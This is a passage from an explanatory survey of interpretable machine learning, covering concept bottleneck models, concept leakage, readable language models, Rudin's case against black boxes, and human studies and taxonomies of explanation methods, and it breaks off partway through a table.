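The first stage, $g$, predicts the concepts from the input, and the second, $f$, predicts the label from the concepts alone. Koh and colleagues built a two-stage model that estimates ten features of a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and uses them to grade arthritis. Another identifies 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

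They trained the stages in three ways. In an independent bottleneck, $f$ learns from the true concepts. In a sequential bottleneck, $f$ learns from the concepts predicted by an already trained $g$. A joint bottleneck trains both together, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of concept errors relative to label errors.

| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade (scale 0–3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
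| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions for knees, probably because radiologists themselves use these features to assign the arthritis grade, so an x-ray contains little else that the model needs. A sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the knee data did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. For birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Bottlenecks can make a model rely less on misleading clues, however. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned each species its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and pasted the training birds onto it. When they switched the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the bottlenecks 48–50%.

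The main attraction is that people can correct a concept's value by hand. Suppose the bank's network reads account statements, estimates income and savings, and puts them into the loan formula. It estimates B's savings at 0.2 because it missed a second account holding 0.3. A loan officer corrects the savings to 0.5, which raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8, and the bank approves the loan.

Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues copied the corrections from the dataset's own labels, with no doctor taking part, and they call the bird results optimistic because they assume that experts never make mistakes. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), which uses a written caption as the bottleneck, reports gains of 12.2 to 13.8 points on the most misclassified classes after adding one concept to each caption. The concept came from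 the correct class, so a person would already need to know the answer to make the same edit. As a useful control, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) repeats its edits with the concept labels shuffled, and concludes that the benefit depends on the match between names and concepts.

### When concepts leak

A concept score can contain information about something other than the concept it is named after, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the first stage of a loan model estimates the probability that an applicant has a steady job. Every applicant has one, but the model gives 0.95 to homeowners and 0.90 to tenants, and the second stage approves anyone above 0.93. The loan officer's screen shows "steady job: yes" for all of them, while the decision depends on whether they own a home.

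Leakage makes the explanation false and corrections unpredictable. An officer who confirms a tenant's job by changing 0.90 to 1 gets an approval, although the job was never the reason for the refusal. Koh and colleagues saw a similar failure in a joint model that gave concept errors too little weight. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its arthritis grades slightly less accurate. They attributed this to a poor match between the model's concepts and the real ones, which leakage could explain.

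Developers can round each concept to yes or no before the second stage, which would stop the leak in the loan example but also discard legitimate uncertainty. Training the second stage on true concepts also helps, because those labels contain no hidden signals. A third option is to limit how many concepts each decision can use. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a measure of this number was proposed with an image model called VLG-CBM, to control leakage and make comparisons fairer.

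The label can also get into the concepts through the training data. Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT list concepts for each class of text and scored every text for every concept with a separate language tool. They then set a text's score to zero for any concept listed under a different class. If "great acting" is on the list for positive film reviews, a negative review that praises the acting gets zero for it. This step raised accuracy on film reviews from 90.1% to 94.1%, but also teaches the model that "great acting" means something closer to "a positive review that mentions acting".

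### Who knows the concepts

A bottleneck helps people only as far as they understand its concepts. A radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can look at the x-ray and correct the model. The patient can read "joint space narrowing" on the same screen but cannot check it, and may not know whether narrowing is good or bad. The bird model suits a wider audience because, as Koh and colleagues point out, people can recognise a wing colour more easily than an exact species. In the loan case, B is best placed to correct the savings figure, but only the bank can change the threshold.

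Collecting concepts that suit an expert takes work, because someone has to label them in thousands of training examples. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to propose the concepts and another model to match them to images. They report accuracy similar to or better than that of black-box models. This saves labour, but no radiologist or birdwatcher has confirmed that the model recognises the concepts correctly. Concept predictions become less reliable without labelled data, according to *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024).

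*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) goes further by letting a language model learn its own concepts at several layers. A developer can inspect these concepts, but even a subject specialist must first work out what each one represents, as with sparse autoencoder features. For B, a letter based on "concept 17" would be no better than one based on a hidden unit.

### Language models built to be read

A bottleneck has very little effect on accuracy when a model sorts texts into classes. Sun and colleagues' models used between 208 and 476 concepts and scored 94.1% on film reviews, against 94.6% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. On business reviews they scored slightly higher, at 98.1% against 97.8%. Writing text is harder, because no short list of concepts covers everything a model might need to write.

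Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, deal with this by adding room for what the list leaves out. They work at Guide Labs, the company that built the model, Steerling-8B. It has a library of over 33,000 concepts, which their software used to annotate more than a trillion tokens of training text. Just before the output, the model's internal state is a sum of named concepts, an unnamed part and a remainder. In simplified form, the score for a token $y$ is

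$$\ell_y = \sum_k c_k\,(e_k \cdot W_y) + u \cdot W_y + r \cdot W_y$$

where $c_k$ is the strength of concept $k$, $e_k$ is its direction, $u$ is the unnamed part, $r$ is the remainder and $W_y$ is the token's row in the output layer. If a "legal language" concept has a strength of 2 and its direction contributes 0.5 to the score for "plaintiff", it adds 1 to that score. Turning the concept down lowers the score by a known amount.

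The addition is exact, but it describes only the last step. An ordinary transformer with billions of weights still determines how strong each concept is, and the first stage of any deep bottleneck likewise relies on an ordinary network. A user can see that "legal language" raised a score without learning why the model detected it.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times more computing in training. That comparison mixes the performance lost to the bottleneck with the effect of less training. Their smaller experiments separate the two better, and suggest that the loss from the bottleneck is small and doesn't grow with scale. These are a company's claims about its own product, and independent tests would make them more convincing.

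OpenAI has also tried to make the inner calculation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes a concept less likely to be spread over many units. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping good performance, fixing each removed unit at its average value. Across 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

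One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer has one unit that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the last position. The full circuit has nine connections.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and the model did choose the wrong closing bracket for long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting an unexpected failure is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit.

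Gao and colleagues studied three circuits in detail, each of which took about a day of a researcher's time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can also be explained one at a time, unlike those of dense models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The audience is also small, since only a specialist could use a diagram of nine connections between numbered units.

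### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She thinks post-hoc explanations are unfaithful to some degree, and that people often justify them with a mistaken belief that complicated models predict better. She is mainly discussing structured data, such as a table of incomes and prior arrests, where each input already has a meaning.

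Rudin's evidence includes the three rules that predict arrests about as well as COMPAS. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models were just as accurate, and an additive model that Rudin worked on won a prize. In a project on New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from being able to read the results, find errors in the data and try again.

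Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each of COMPAS's roughly 130 factors wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake in a survey is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%.

Rudin offers a reason to expect good simple models. Finite data usually fit many different models about equally well, and she calls this collection the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand. Finding it can take a lot of computing. The algorithm behind the three rules minimises

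$$\text{share of errors} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

so with $\lambda = 0.01$ it adds a rule only if that removes at least one error in every 100 cases. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues still accept a trade-off, and say that single decision trees generalise poorly to new data. Lipton objects that a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs to match a deep network, and is then no longer decomposable. He also warns that insisting on transparency to win doctors' trust could hold back improvements in health care if a less transparent model would lead to better treatment.

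The Rashomon argument is a hypothesis about how often good simple models exist, and it can't show that one exists for a given task. It is weakest for images, text and large models. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where a short list of pixels explains nothing. She proposes prototype networks for them, but the similarities these networks find may not match what people see. Concept bottleneck models for identifying birds lost up to 6.8 percentage points of accuracy. Interpretable text classifiers lose almost no accuracy, but fully interpretable language models perform far worse than the best language models.

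These objections largely don't affect her policy proposals, because the proposals apply only where an alternative exists. One would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A bank that scores applicants on income and savings would have trouble justifying a deep network under either rule. If the bank used a language model to extract figures from B's letters and bank statements, it could still use an additive model to make the decision from those figures, and B could check whether the language model had copied them correctly.

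## Testing whether an explanation works for its audience

Rudin expects people to understand a short list of rules better than a black box. Researchers need to test explanations on readers to find out whether this is true, or whether a heatmap helps a doctor. They need people like applicant B to find out whether B understood the letter or did anything useful with it. They can test faithfulness without readers, because it depends only on the explanation and the model.

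### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do. In an application-grounded evaluation, people do the real job. For example, doctors diagnose patients using the explanation, and researchers record whether the doctors catch more errors. It is important to compare the explanation with one from a person, since a heatmap may help a little but much less than a sentence from a colleague. These tests give the strongest evidence, but experts' time is expensive. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), researchers who study language models rarely run such tests.

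In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, so researchers can recruit laypeople. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation). They might also say what would have to change to get a different output (counterfactual simulation). For instance, they could read B's letter and say how much more B needed in savings. Both simulation tasks have right answers, while choosing between explanations only measures what people prefer.

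In a functionally grounded evaluation, researchers measure a formal property, such as the number of rules in a list, without using human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate after tests with people have shown that the property matters.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested how well 1,000 participants could follow a model. They counted the operations needed to run the model by hand, then asked participants to work out its output and predict how that output would change if the input changed slightly. People made more mistakes as the number of operations rose. The count is therefore a reasonable proxy for how well people can follow a model, but not for whether following it improves their decisions.

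Some researchers now use language models in place of human readers. Mayne and colleagues had five language models predict another model's answers, and most of the evidence for XstrAI comes from rankings by three language models. These tests are functionally grounded under Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification because no person takes part. An explanation that works for a language model may still be unclear to a patient.

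### The recipient's error before and after

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*, propose a measure that names its audience. They call a procedure δ-interpretable for a recipient if

$$e_{\text{after}} \le \delta \cdot e_{\text{before}}$$

where $e$ is the recipient's expected error on some task before and after the procedure. The smallest δ that satisfies this is the ratio of the two errors. If a loan officer's error in predicting who will repay falls from 0.30 to 0.15, δ is 0.5. If it stays at 0.30, δ is 1, and if the explanation confuses the officer and the error rises to 0.36, δ is 1.2. Any procedure is δ-interpretable for a large enough δ, so the label means nothing without the number.

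The recipient can be a person or a simple model, but it has to remain the same kind of recipient. In one of the paper's examples, a complex model predicts people's medical costs from 264 groups of diagnoses, and the recipient is a linear model that uses 32. The linear model couldn't use an explanation of how two diagnoses interact, because it can only add up separate effects. Even if the explanation were true and important, δ would still be 1 for this recipient. It is less clear what "the same kind of recipient" means for people, who can learn new ways of thinking from an explanation.

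The definition in an earlier text, *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), required the procedure to communicate information to the recipient. The later version requires only that the procedure produce a better model of the same kind. Under that version, a bank could get a good score by replacing a loan officer's rule of thumb with a more accurate one, without explaining anything.

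A more serious problem is that the error measures performance on the task rather than understanding of the model. The loan officer might have learned something about borrowers without understanding how the bank's network works. A faithful explanation might also show that the model is useless, which is valuable to know, without improving the officer's predictions at all.

To measure understanding of the model, researchers can instead count mistakes in predicting its output. If δ is the ratio of the two errors, Mayne and colleagues' normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is $1 - \delta$.

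### Information the reader doesn't already have

Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, measure how far an explanation $e$ reduces a reader's uncertainty about a prediction $\hat y$. They represent what the reader already understands about the case by a summary, $u$, such as the prediction the reader would make from a simple rule. The value of the explanation is the conditional mutual information

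$$I(e; \hat y \mid u) = H(\hat y \mid u) - H(\hat y \mid u, e)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no prediction that the reader would guess correctly with probability $p$,

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Someone with no idea whether the bank will approve a loan has $p = 0.5$ and an uncertainty of 1 bit, so an explanation that removes all doubt is worth 1 bit. A loan officer who would already be right 89% of the time has an uncertainty of about 0.5 bit, which is the most any explanation can be worth to the officer.

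The best explanation can also differ between readers. Suppose a score is three times income plus twice savings plus years in the job, and the three inputs are independent, normally distributed and scaled to have a variance of 1. The score's variance is $9 + 4 + 1 = 14$. If an explanation can reveal only one input, it should give the income to a reader who knows none of them, which reduces the variance to 5 and provides $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(14/5)$, or about 0.74 bits, of information. A reader who already knows the income should get the savings, which reduce the variance from 5 to 1 and provide about 1.16 bits.

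This method requires the reader's own summaries of a sample of cases. The software then looks for the few inputs that, together with those summaries, best predict the model's output. Jung and Nardelli tried it on an aerial photograph of Helsinki, predicting the brightness of a pixel from nearby ones. They used the average brightness of those nearby pixels in place of a reader's summary, so they didn't test the method on people.

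The measure's main weakness is that it counts information readers may be unable to use. If the bank wrote B's letter in a language B can't read, the letter would get the same score because it would contain the same information. The measure is better understood as an upper limit on what a reader could learn. It also gives the highest possible score to a letter that only repeats "refused", because that removes all uncertainty about the decision.

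Jung and Nardelli avoid such cases by restricting which explanations the software can choose, for instance to a few of the inputs. But somebody then has to decide which explanations readers can understand, because the formula doesn't determine that. Dhurandhar and colleagues' ratio better accounts for whether readers understand an explanation, since an unreadable letter wouldn't reduce B's error.

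### Four outcomes that can differ

Experiments with people measure at least four outcomes. Satisfaction is whether readers like an explanation, trust it or feel that they understand it. Understanding is whether they can answer questions about the model correctly. Decision accuracy is how often their decisions are right. Appropriate reliance is following the model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

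An explanation can improve decisions overall while leading people to follow wrong advice more often. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no advice in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, doctors follow 90% of the right advice and override half of the wrong advice, so they get $72 + 10 = 82$ cases right. With explanations, they follow all the right advice but override only a fifth of the wrong advice, so they get $80 + 4 = 84$ right. If the model is then used at a hospital where it is right in only 60 of 100 cases, doctors who follow and override advice at the same rates would get 74 right without explanations and 68 with them.

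*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) shows that people's ratings of explanations may not predict how accurately they make decisions with them. People made decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, or with recommendations and explanations. Recommendations raised accuracy from 46% to 72%, with or without explanations. Of the 65 people who got explanations, 65% trusted the AI that explained itself with general rules more than the one that gave examples, and 68% found it more helpful. But the two kinds of explanation led to equally accurate decisions.

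Researchers have studied users' satisfaction and related perceptions more than their decisions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022) reviewed 58 studies of end users and grouped the effects of explanations under trust, transparency, understandability, usability and fairness, with no category for whether people make better decisions.

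The evidence is weak even for trust. In Langer and colleagues' review, dozens of publications claimed that explanations help people trust a system to the right degree, but the review lists only 11 that investigated this. Two of these found a clear benefit, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

### Laypeople and apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured understanding, decisions and reliance separately. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, they asked laypeople to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model that used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some people saw the model's formula, which, for example, added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the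 same predicted prices, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so a short, visible formula improved understanding. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

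The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave almost the same results. People who saw the full eight-feature formula were the least accurate at predicting the model's output and made larger errors on ordinary apartments.

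One might expect a visible formula to expose the mistake, since anyone can see that three bathrooms add $1,050,000. The last two experiments suggest that people were too busy with the formula to notice how odd the apartment was. In the third, 999 people estimated every price before they saw the model. The researchers measured how far they then moved towards its prediction, using the weight of advice:

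$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The two-feature formula made no meaningful difference to this weight, but people who saw a formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth experiment, the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared for people who also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments.

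These are unusually good experiments, because the researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance and repeated the central result. They don't show that explanations in general make people worse at spotting mistakes, because the participants were online workers who earned the same flat fee even if they made an expensive mistake, and the formula came from a simple model, not a deep network. But the results show that understanding a model better doesn't guarantee better decisions. They also suggest an inexpensive improvement for the bank, which could have loan officers record their own view of an application before they see the score.

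### Readers who know about AI

Technical training doesn't reliably prevent these problems. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use two explanation tools, one that draws the curves of an additive model and one that computes SHAP values. They watched 11 data scientists look for common problems in a dataset and a model, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Since these tools were built for data scientists, the bank can't assume that its own developers read SHAP charts correctly. But the study didn't include laypeople for comparison, so it doesn't show which audience makes more mistakes.

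Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared two audiences, people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded space explorers. All three made the same moves. One gave reasons for each move in ordinary language, one only described what it was doing, and one displayed the Q-values behind its choices, which are numbers that estimate how good each possible action is. Participants rated the robots on confidence, intelligence, understandability, friendliness and whether they deserved a second chance, and explained their preferences in writing.

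People with and without an AI background both trusted the numbers too much, and those with an AI background were more inclined to do so. According to *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same study, people with an AI background assumed the numbers could be useful later, even if they didn't understand them at the time. People without one relied on a different mental shortcut. A developer could exploit either tendency by displaying impressive but manipulated figures.

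The robots behaved identically, so the ratings can only reflect how they explained themselves. But the study measured perceptions, so it can't show whether either group would have relied on the robots more appropriately.

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) tested whether people's characteristics were related to how they used, understood and trusted a system that flagged inappropriate comments and explained why. Among 149 participants, very few characteristics mattered, and only age and openness, a personality trait, were associated with actual understanding. This is evidence against writing a separate explanation for every combination of education and personality. It doesn't contradict Ehsan and colleagues, who studied how people perceive explanations. It also provides little evidence about differences as large as the one between B and a developer, who ask different questions.

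### Physicians with correct advice

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested professionals on a task close to their real work. The 222 participants, who were radiologists or physicians in internal or emergency medicine, each diagnosed eight patients from a chest x-ray and a short description. They also received advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. In some cases the x-ray had marks showing where to look. The analysis used six of the eight patients.

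| Average effect | Internal and emergency physicians | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on accuracy | +5.66% (p = 0.042) | +3.41% (p = 0.120) |
| Marks on rating of the advice (scale 1–7) | +0.24 (p = 0.011) | +0.11 (p = 0.195) |
| AI label on confidence in own diagnosis (scale 1–7) | +0.06 (p = 0.497) | +0.32 (p < 0.0001) |

Gaube and colleagues conclude that physicians with less training in reading x-rays benefit considerably from the marks. With marks, these physicians performed about as well as the radiologists. This is some of the most direct evidence that the same explanation can help one audience more than another, but it is not conclusive. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other don't establish that the effects differ, and the regression on accuracy didn't test whether the benefit of the marks depended on expertise. On the hardest case, the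 marks appeared to help radiologists substantially too.

The advice was also always correct, so a physician who copied it without thinking would have got every diagnosis right. The experiment therefore shows that marks can make good advice more effective, but it did not test whether they help physicians recognise bad advice.

### Clinicians with biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave clinicians both good and bad advice from AI models. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician saw some cases without a model, some with an ordinary model's predictions and some with those of a deliberately biased model. One biased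 model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the x-rays to explain the predictions.

| Condition | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without a model (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The biased models did far more harm than the ordinary model did good. The heatmaps reduced that harm by only about 2 points, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. They highlighted what the biased models had responded to, which was sometimes irrelevant to the diagnosis, but most clinicians evidently didn't take this as a warning.

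This result matters for safety because people often justify explanations as a way for professionals to catch a model's mistakes. The result is specific to heatmaps, which show a location but don't give a reason. A written explanation that the model rated the patient high-risk because of age might have worked better, but the apartment experiments are a reason to test that before relying on it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

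Some recent studies still measure people's impressions. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that written explanations produced only a modest, statistically non-significant increase (p = 0.272) in how accurate people thought an AI system was. Ratings varied widely, so the text may have helped some people and not others. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how explanations generated by a language model affect perceived understanding and perceived trust when people look at visual explanations.

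Thinking that a system is accurate is different from feeling that one understands it, so a study of one impression can't directly confirm or contradict a study of the other. Neither impression shows whether people caught more mistakes. The XstrAI reader study of August 2026 also relied on ratings, from only 15 people. None of these findings overturns the earlier evidence from experiments on apartment prices and biased medical models. Repeating those experiments with newer explanations would be much more informative than collecting more ratings.

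### How few papers test with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database with a librarian and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested an explanation with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

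That percentage is almost certainly too low. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" almost directly before a word such as "test" or "interview". The abstracts by Gaube and colleagues and by Ehsan and colleagues contain no such phrase, so the search would have missed two of the better experiments on audiences. The total also includes papers that may never have claimed to explain anything to a particular group. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

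They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that only one in five tested explanations with users. This survey covers far fewer papers, but it is probably a better guide to research on new methods.

Suh and colleagues' more reliable finding is that, among the papers they read that mentioned human testing or feedback in this way, nearly half had not tested their explanations with people. Some claimed that their model was explainable by design and needed no test. Others had compared their model's output with labels that people had written earlier, which can show that the two match but not that anyone understood the explanation.

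Many of the tests that researchers did run were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students even when the intended readers were doctors, pilots or security specialists. Almost any readable explanation would have passed some of the tests, which asked only whether it was "explainable" or compared it with an alternative that contained obvious errors.

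People in B's position are especially rare in this research. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants estimated prices for apartments they weren't buying, the medical experiments tested clinicians, and the XstrAI study used laypeople in place of patients. A refused applicant has more at stake than any of them, and may read a letter more carefully or with more suspicion. A bank could find out by sending different versions of its refusal letter to real applicants and recording how many spot errors in their data, appeal successfully or qualify for a loan later.

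## Sorting methods by technique and by audience

A bank that wants to test several versions of B's refusal letter first has to choose which explanation methods to use, and there are far more than it could try. Researchers have published many taxonomies of these methods, but most group them by how they work or what they produce and give little guidance on who could use the results.

### What researchers sort by

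*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. The papers share only a few distinctions, including stage (intrinsic or post-hoc explanations) and scope (local or global explanations). Many also consider applicability, which is whether a post-hoc method works on any model (model-agnostic) or only on certain types (model-specific). Beyond these distinctions, Speith found four approaches to sorting methods.

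| Approach | What determines a method's group | Examples of groups | Readers it suits best, according to Speith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning | How the method gets information from the model | Changing the inputs, using the model's structure | People who develop new methods |
| Result | What the method produces | Feature scores, surrogates, examples | People choosing a method for an application |
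| Conceptual | Its place on several separate dimensions | Stage, scope, applicability | People who want an overview of the field |
| Mixed | Some of each | Simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation, local explanation | Newcomers |

The readers in the last column are mostly people who study, build or select explanation methods. A refused applicant would not consult any of these taxonomies, so someone else has to work out what the applicant needs.

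Researchers also sort methods by more practical properties. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) describes a scheme that sorts them by the type of data (tables, images, text, time series or graphs) and the form of the explanation. The bank could use this scheme to rule out every method that needs an image. Calderon and Reichart add another criterion, which is the part of the model that a method explains. SHAP relates inputs to outputs, a probe relates inputs to internal activations, and circuit analysis relates internal components to each other.

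### Two taxonomies in one survey

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sorted the roughly 400 works they reviewed into two taxonomies. The main one first separates transparent models from those that need post-hoc explanation. The transparent models fall into six families: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour models, rule learners, additive models and Bayesian models. The taxonomy divides post-hoc methods into model-agnostic ones and those for particular models, such as tree ensembles or convolutional networks. It then groups them by the form of explanation they produce: text, visualisations, local explanations, examples, simplified models or relevance scores.

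The other taxonomy covers only deep networks. It extends the one in *Explaining Explanations* (2018), which has three groups. The first group explains a network's processing, or why a certain input leads to a certain output, which is like following a program as it runs. The second explains its representations, or what information the network contains, which is like inspecting the program's stored data. The third consists of networks designed to make their own behaviour easier to interpret. In the loan model, showing how B's figures lead to a score of 0.5 explains processing, while saying that the hidden unit measures how far an applicant's total falls short of 1 explains a representation.

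Barredo Arrieta and colleagues suggest that this division could help someone choose a method based on why a model fails, much as programmers choose between debugging tools. That advice is useful to a developer but would not help B, who doesn't know why the model gave a low score and can't inspect it.

The survey defines explainability relative to an audience, but neither taxonomy has a branch for audience. The audience appears mainly in the survey's table of goals, which the researchers call a first criterion for classifying the papers. The table is too broad to guide a choice, since the goal with the most papers, informativeness, applies to every audience. The researchers also say that visualisations are the most suitable way to show complex interactions to people unfamiliar with machine learning, but they cite no comparison with other formats.

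This choice is defensible. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say they organised the techniques so that researchers could look up the ones they need, and researchers usually know what type of model they have. The taxonomies therefore suit the survey's own readers, but they don't put its definition into practice for any other audience.

### Why LIME and SHAP end up in several places

In the main taxonomy, LIME counts as both a simplification and a local explanation. In the taxonomy for deep networks, it is a "linear proxy model" that explains processing. All three descriptions are correct, because LIME imitates the network with a simple formula that holds near one input. The categories overlap because the survey lists "simplification", which is a technique, and "local", which is a scope, as alternatives.

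The survey classes SHAP as a feature-relevance method. SHAP could share a group with LIME, since both give each feature a score and KernelSHAP, like LIME, fits a linear formula. Calderon and Reichart group them as surrogate models within feature attribution. SHAP works on any model but is often used on deep networks, so a reader might look for it under model-agnostic methods or under methods for deep networks.

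Speith found similar disagreements across the eleven papers. Some are only about names, such as "explanation by simplification" and "surrogate model", which mean much the same thing. Others are harder to resolve. For example, McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as a method that changes inputs and integrated gradients as one that uses gradients, while Samek and Müller class integrated gradients as a method that changes inputs and DeepLIFT as one that uses the network's structure. Each classification has some basis, because both methods compare an input with a baseline and both need access to the network's internal calculations.

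Methods that share a group can confuse someone with a practical question as much as methods whose group is disputed. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues discuss counterfactuals and influence functions under feature relevance, alongside SHAP. B could act on a counterfactual but could do very little with a list of influential past borrowers from influence functions.

### Speith's three remedies

Speith's first proposal is a combined taxonomy that treats stage, scope, applicability, functioning, result and output format as separate dimensions. A method can have more than one value on a dimension, so LIME can produce both a surrogate and feature scores. This removes the false choice between "simplification" and "local". The disadvantage is size. For post-hoc methods alone, two scopes, two kinds of applicability, seven output formats, four ways of functioning and three results give

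$$2 \times 2 \times 7 \times 4 \times 3 = 336$$

combinations, even if each method has only one value per dimension. Some combinations make little sense, but nobody could take in the rest at a glance.

The second proposal is a searchable database of methods classified in this way. A psychologist could search it by output format and a programmer by type of model. The third proposal is a decision tree, in which people answer questions to find a suitable method. Speith would allow the same method to appear at the end of several branches and suggests separate trees for areas where lives are at stake.

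*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses the combined taxonomy to guide the choice of methods for a clinical decision-support system. This shows that the taxonomy is usable in practice, but it doesn't show that the taxonomy leads to better choices than a simpler list would.

Output format is the dimension closest to audience. Speith includes it because numbers may not suit laypeople, and text may take too long to read when someone has to decide quickly. But one method's output can be presented in more than one format. Musicco and colleagues based texts for clinicians and patients on SHAP values, and a taxonomy that assigned SHAP to data scientists because it produces numbers would miss this use.

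### Three people and one decision tree

Arya and colleagues had already built a decision tree for AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), IBM's free software toolkit. The first choice is between a static and an interactive explanation, and the second is between explaining the data and explaining the model. For a model, the user then chooses between local and global explanations, and between intrinsic and post-hoc ones. The final choice is between forms such as features, examples and surrogates. Some branches end in a question mark because the toolkit had no method for them.

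Arya and colleagues follow the tree for three people involved in a loan.

| Person | What they want | Path after "static" and "model" | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | To check the recommendation for one applicant | Local, post-hoc, examples | ProtoDash |
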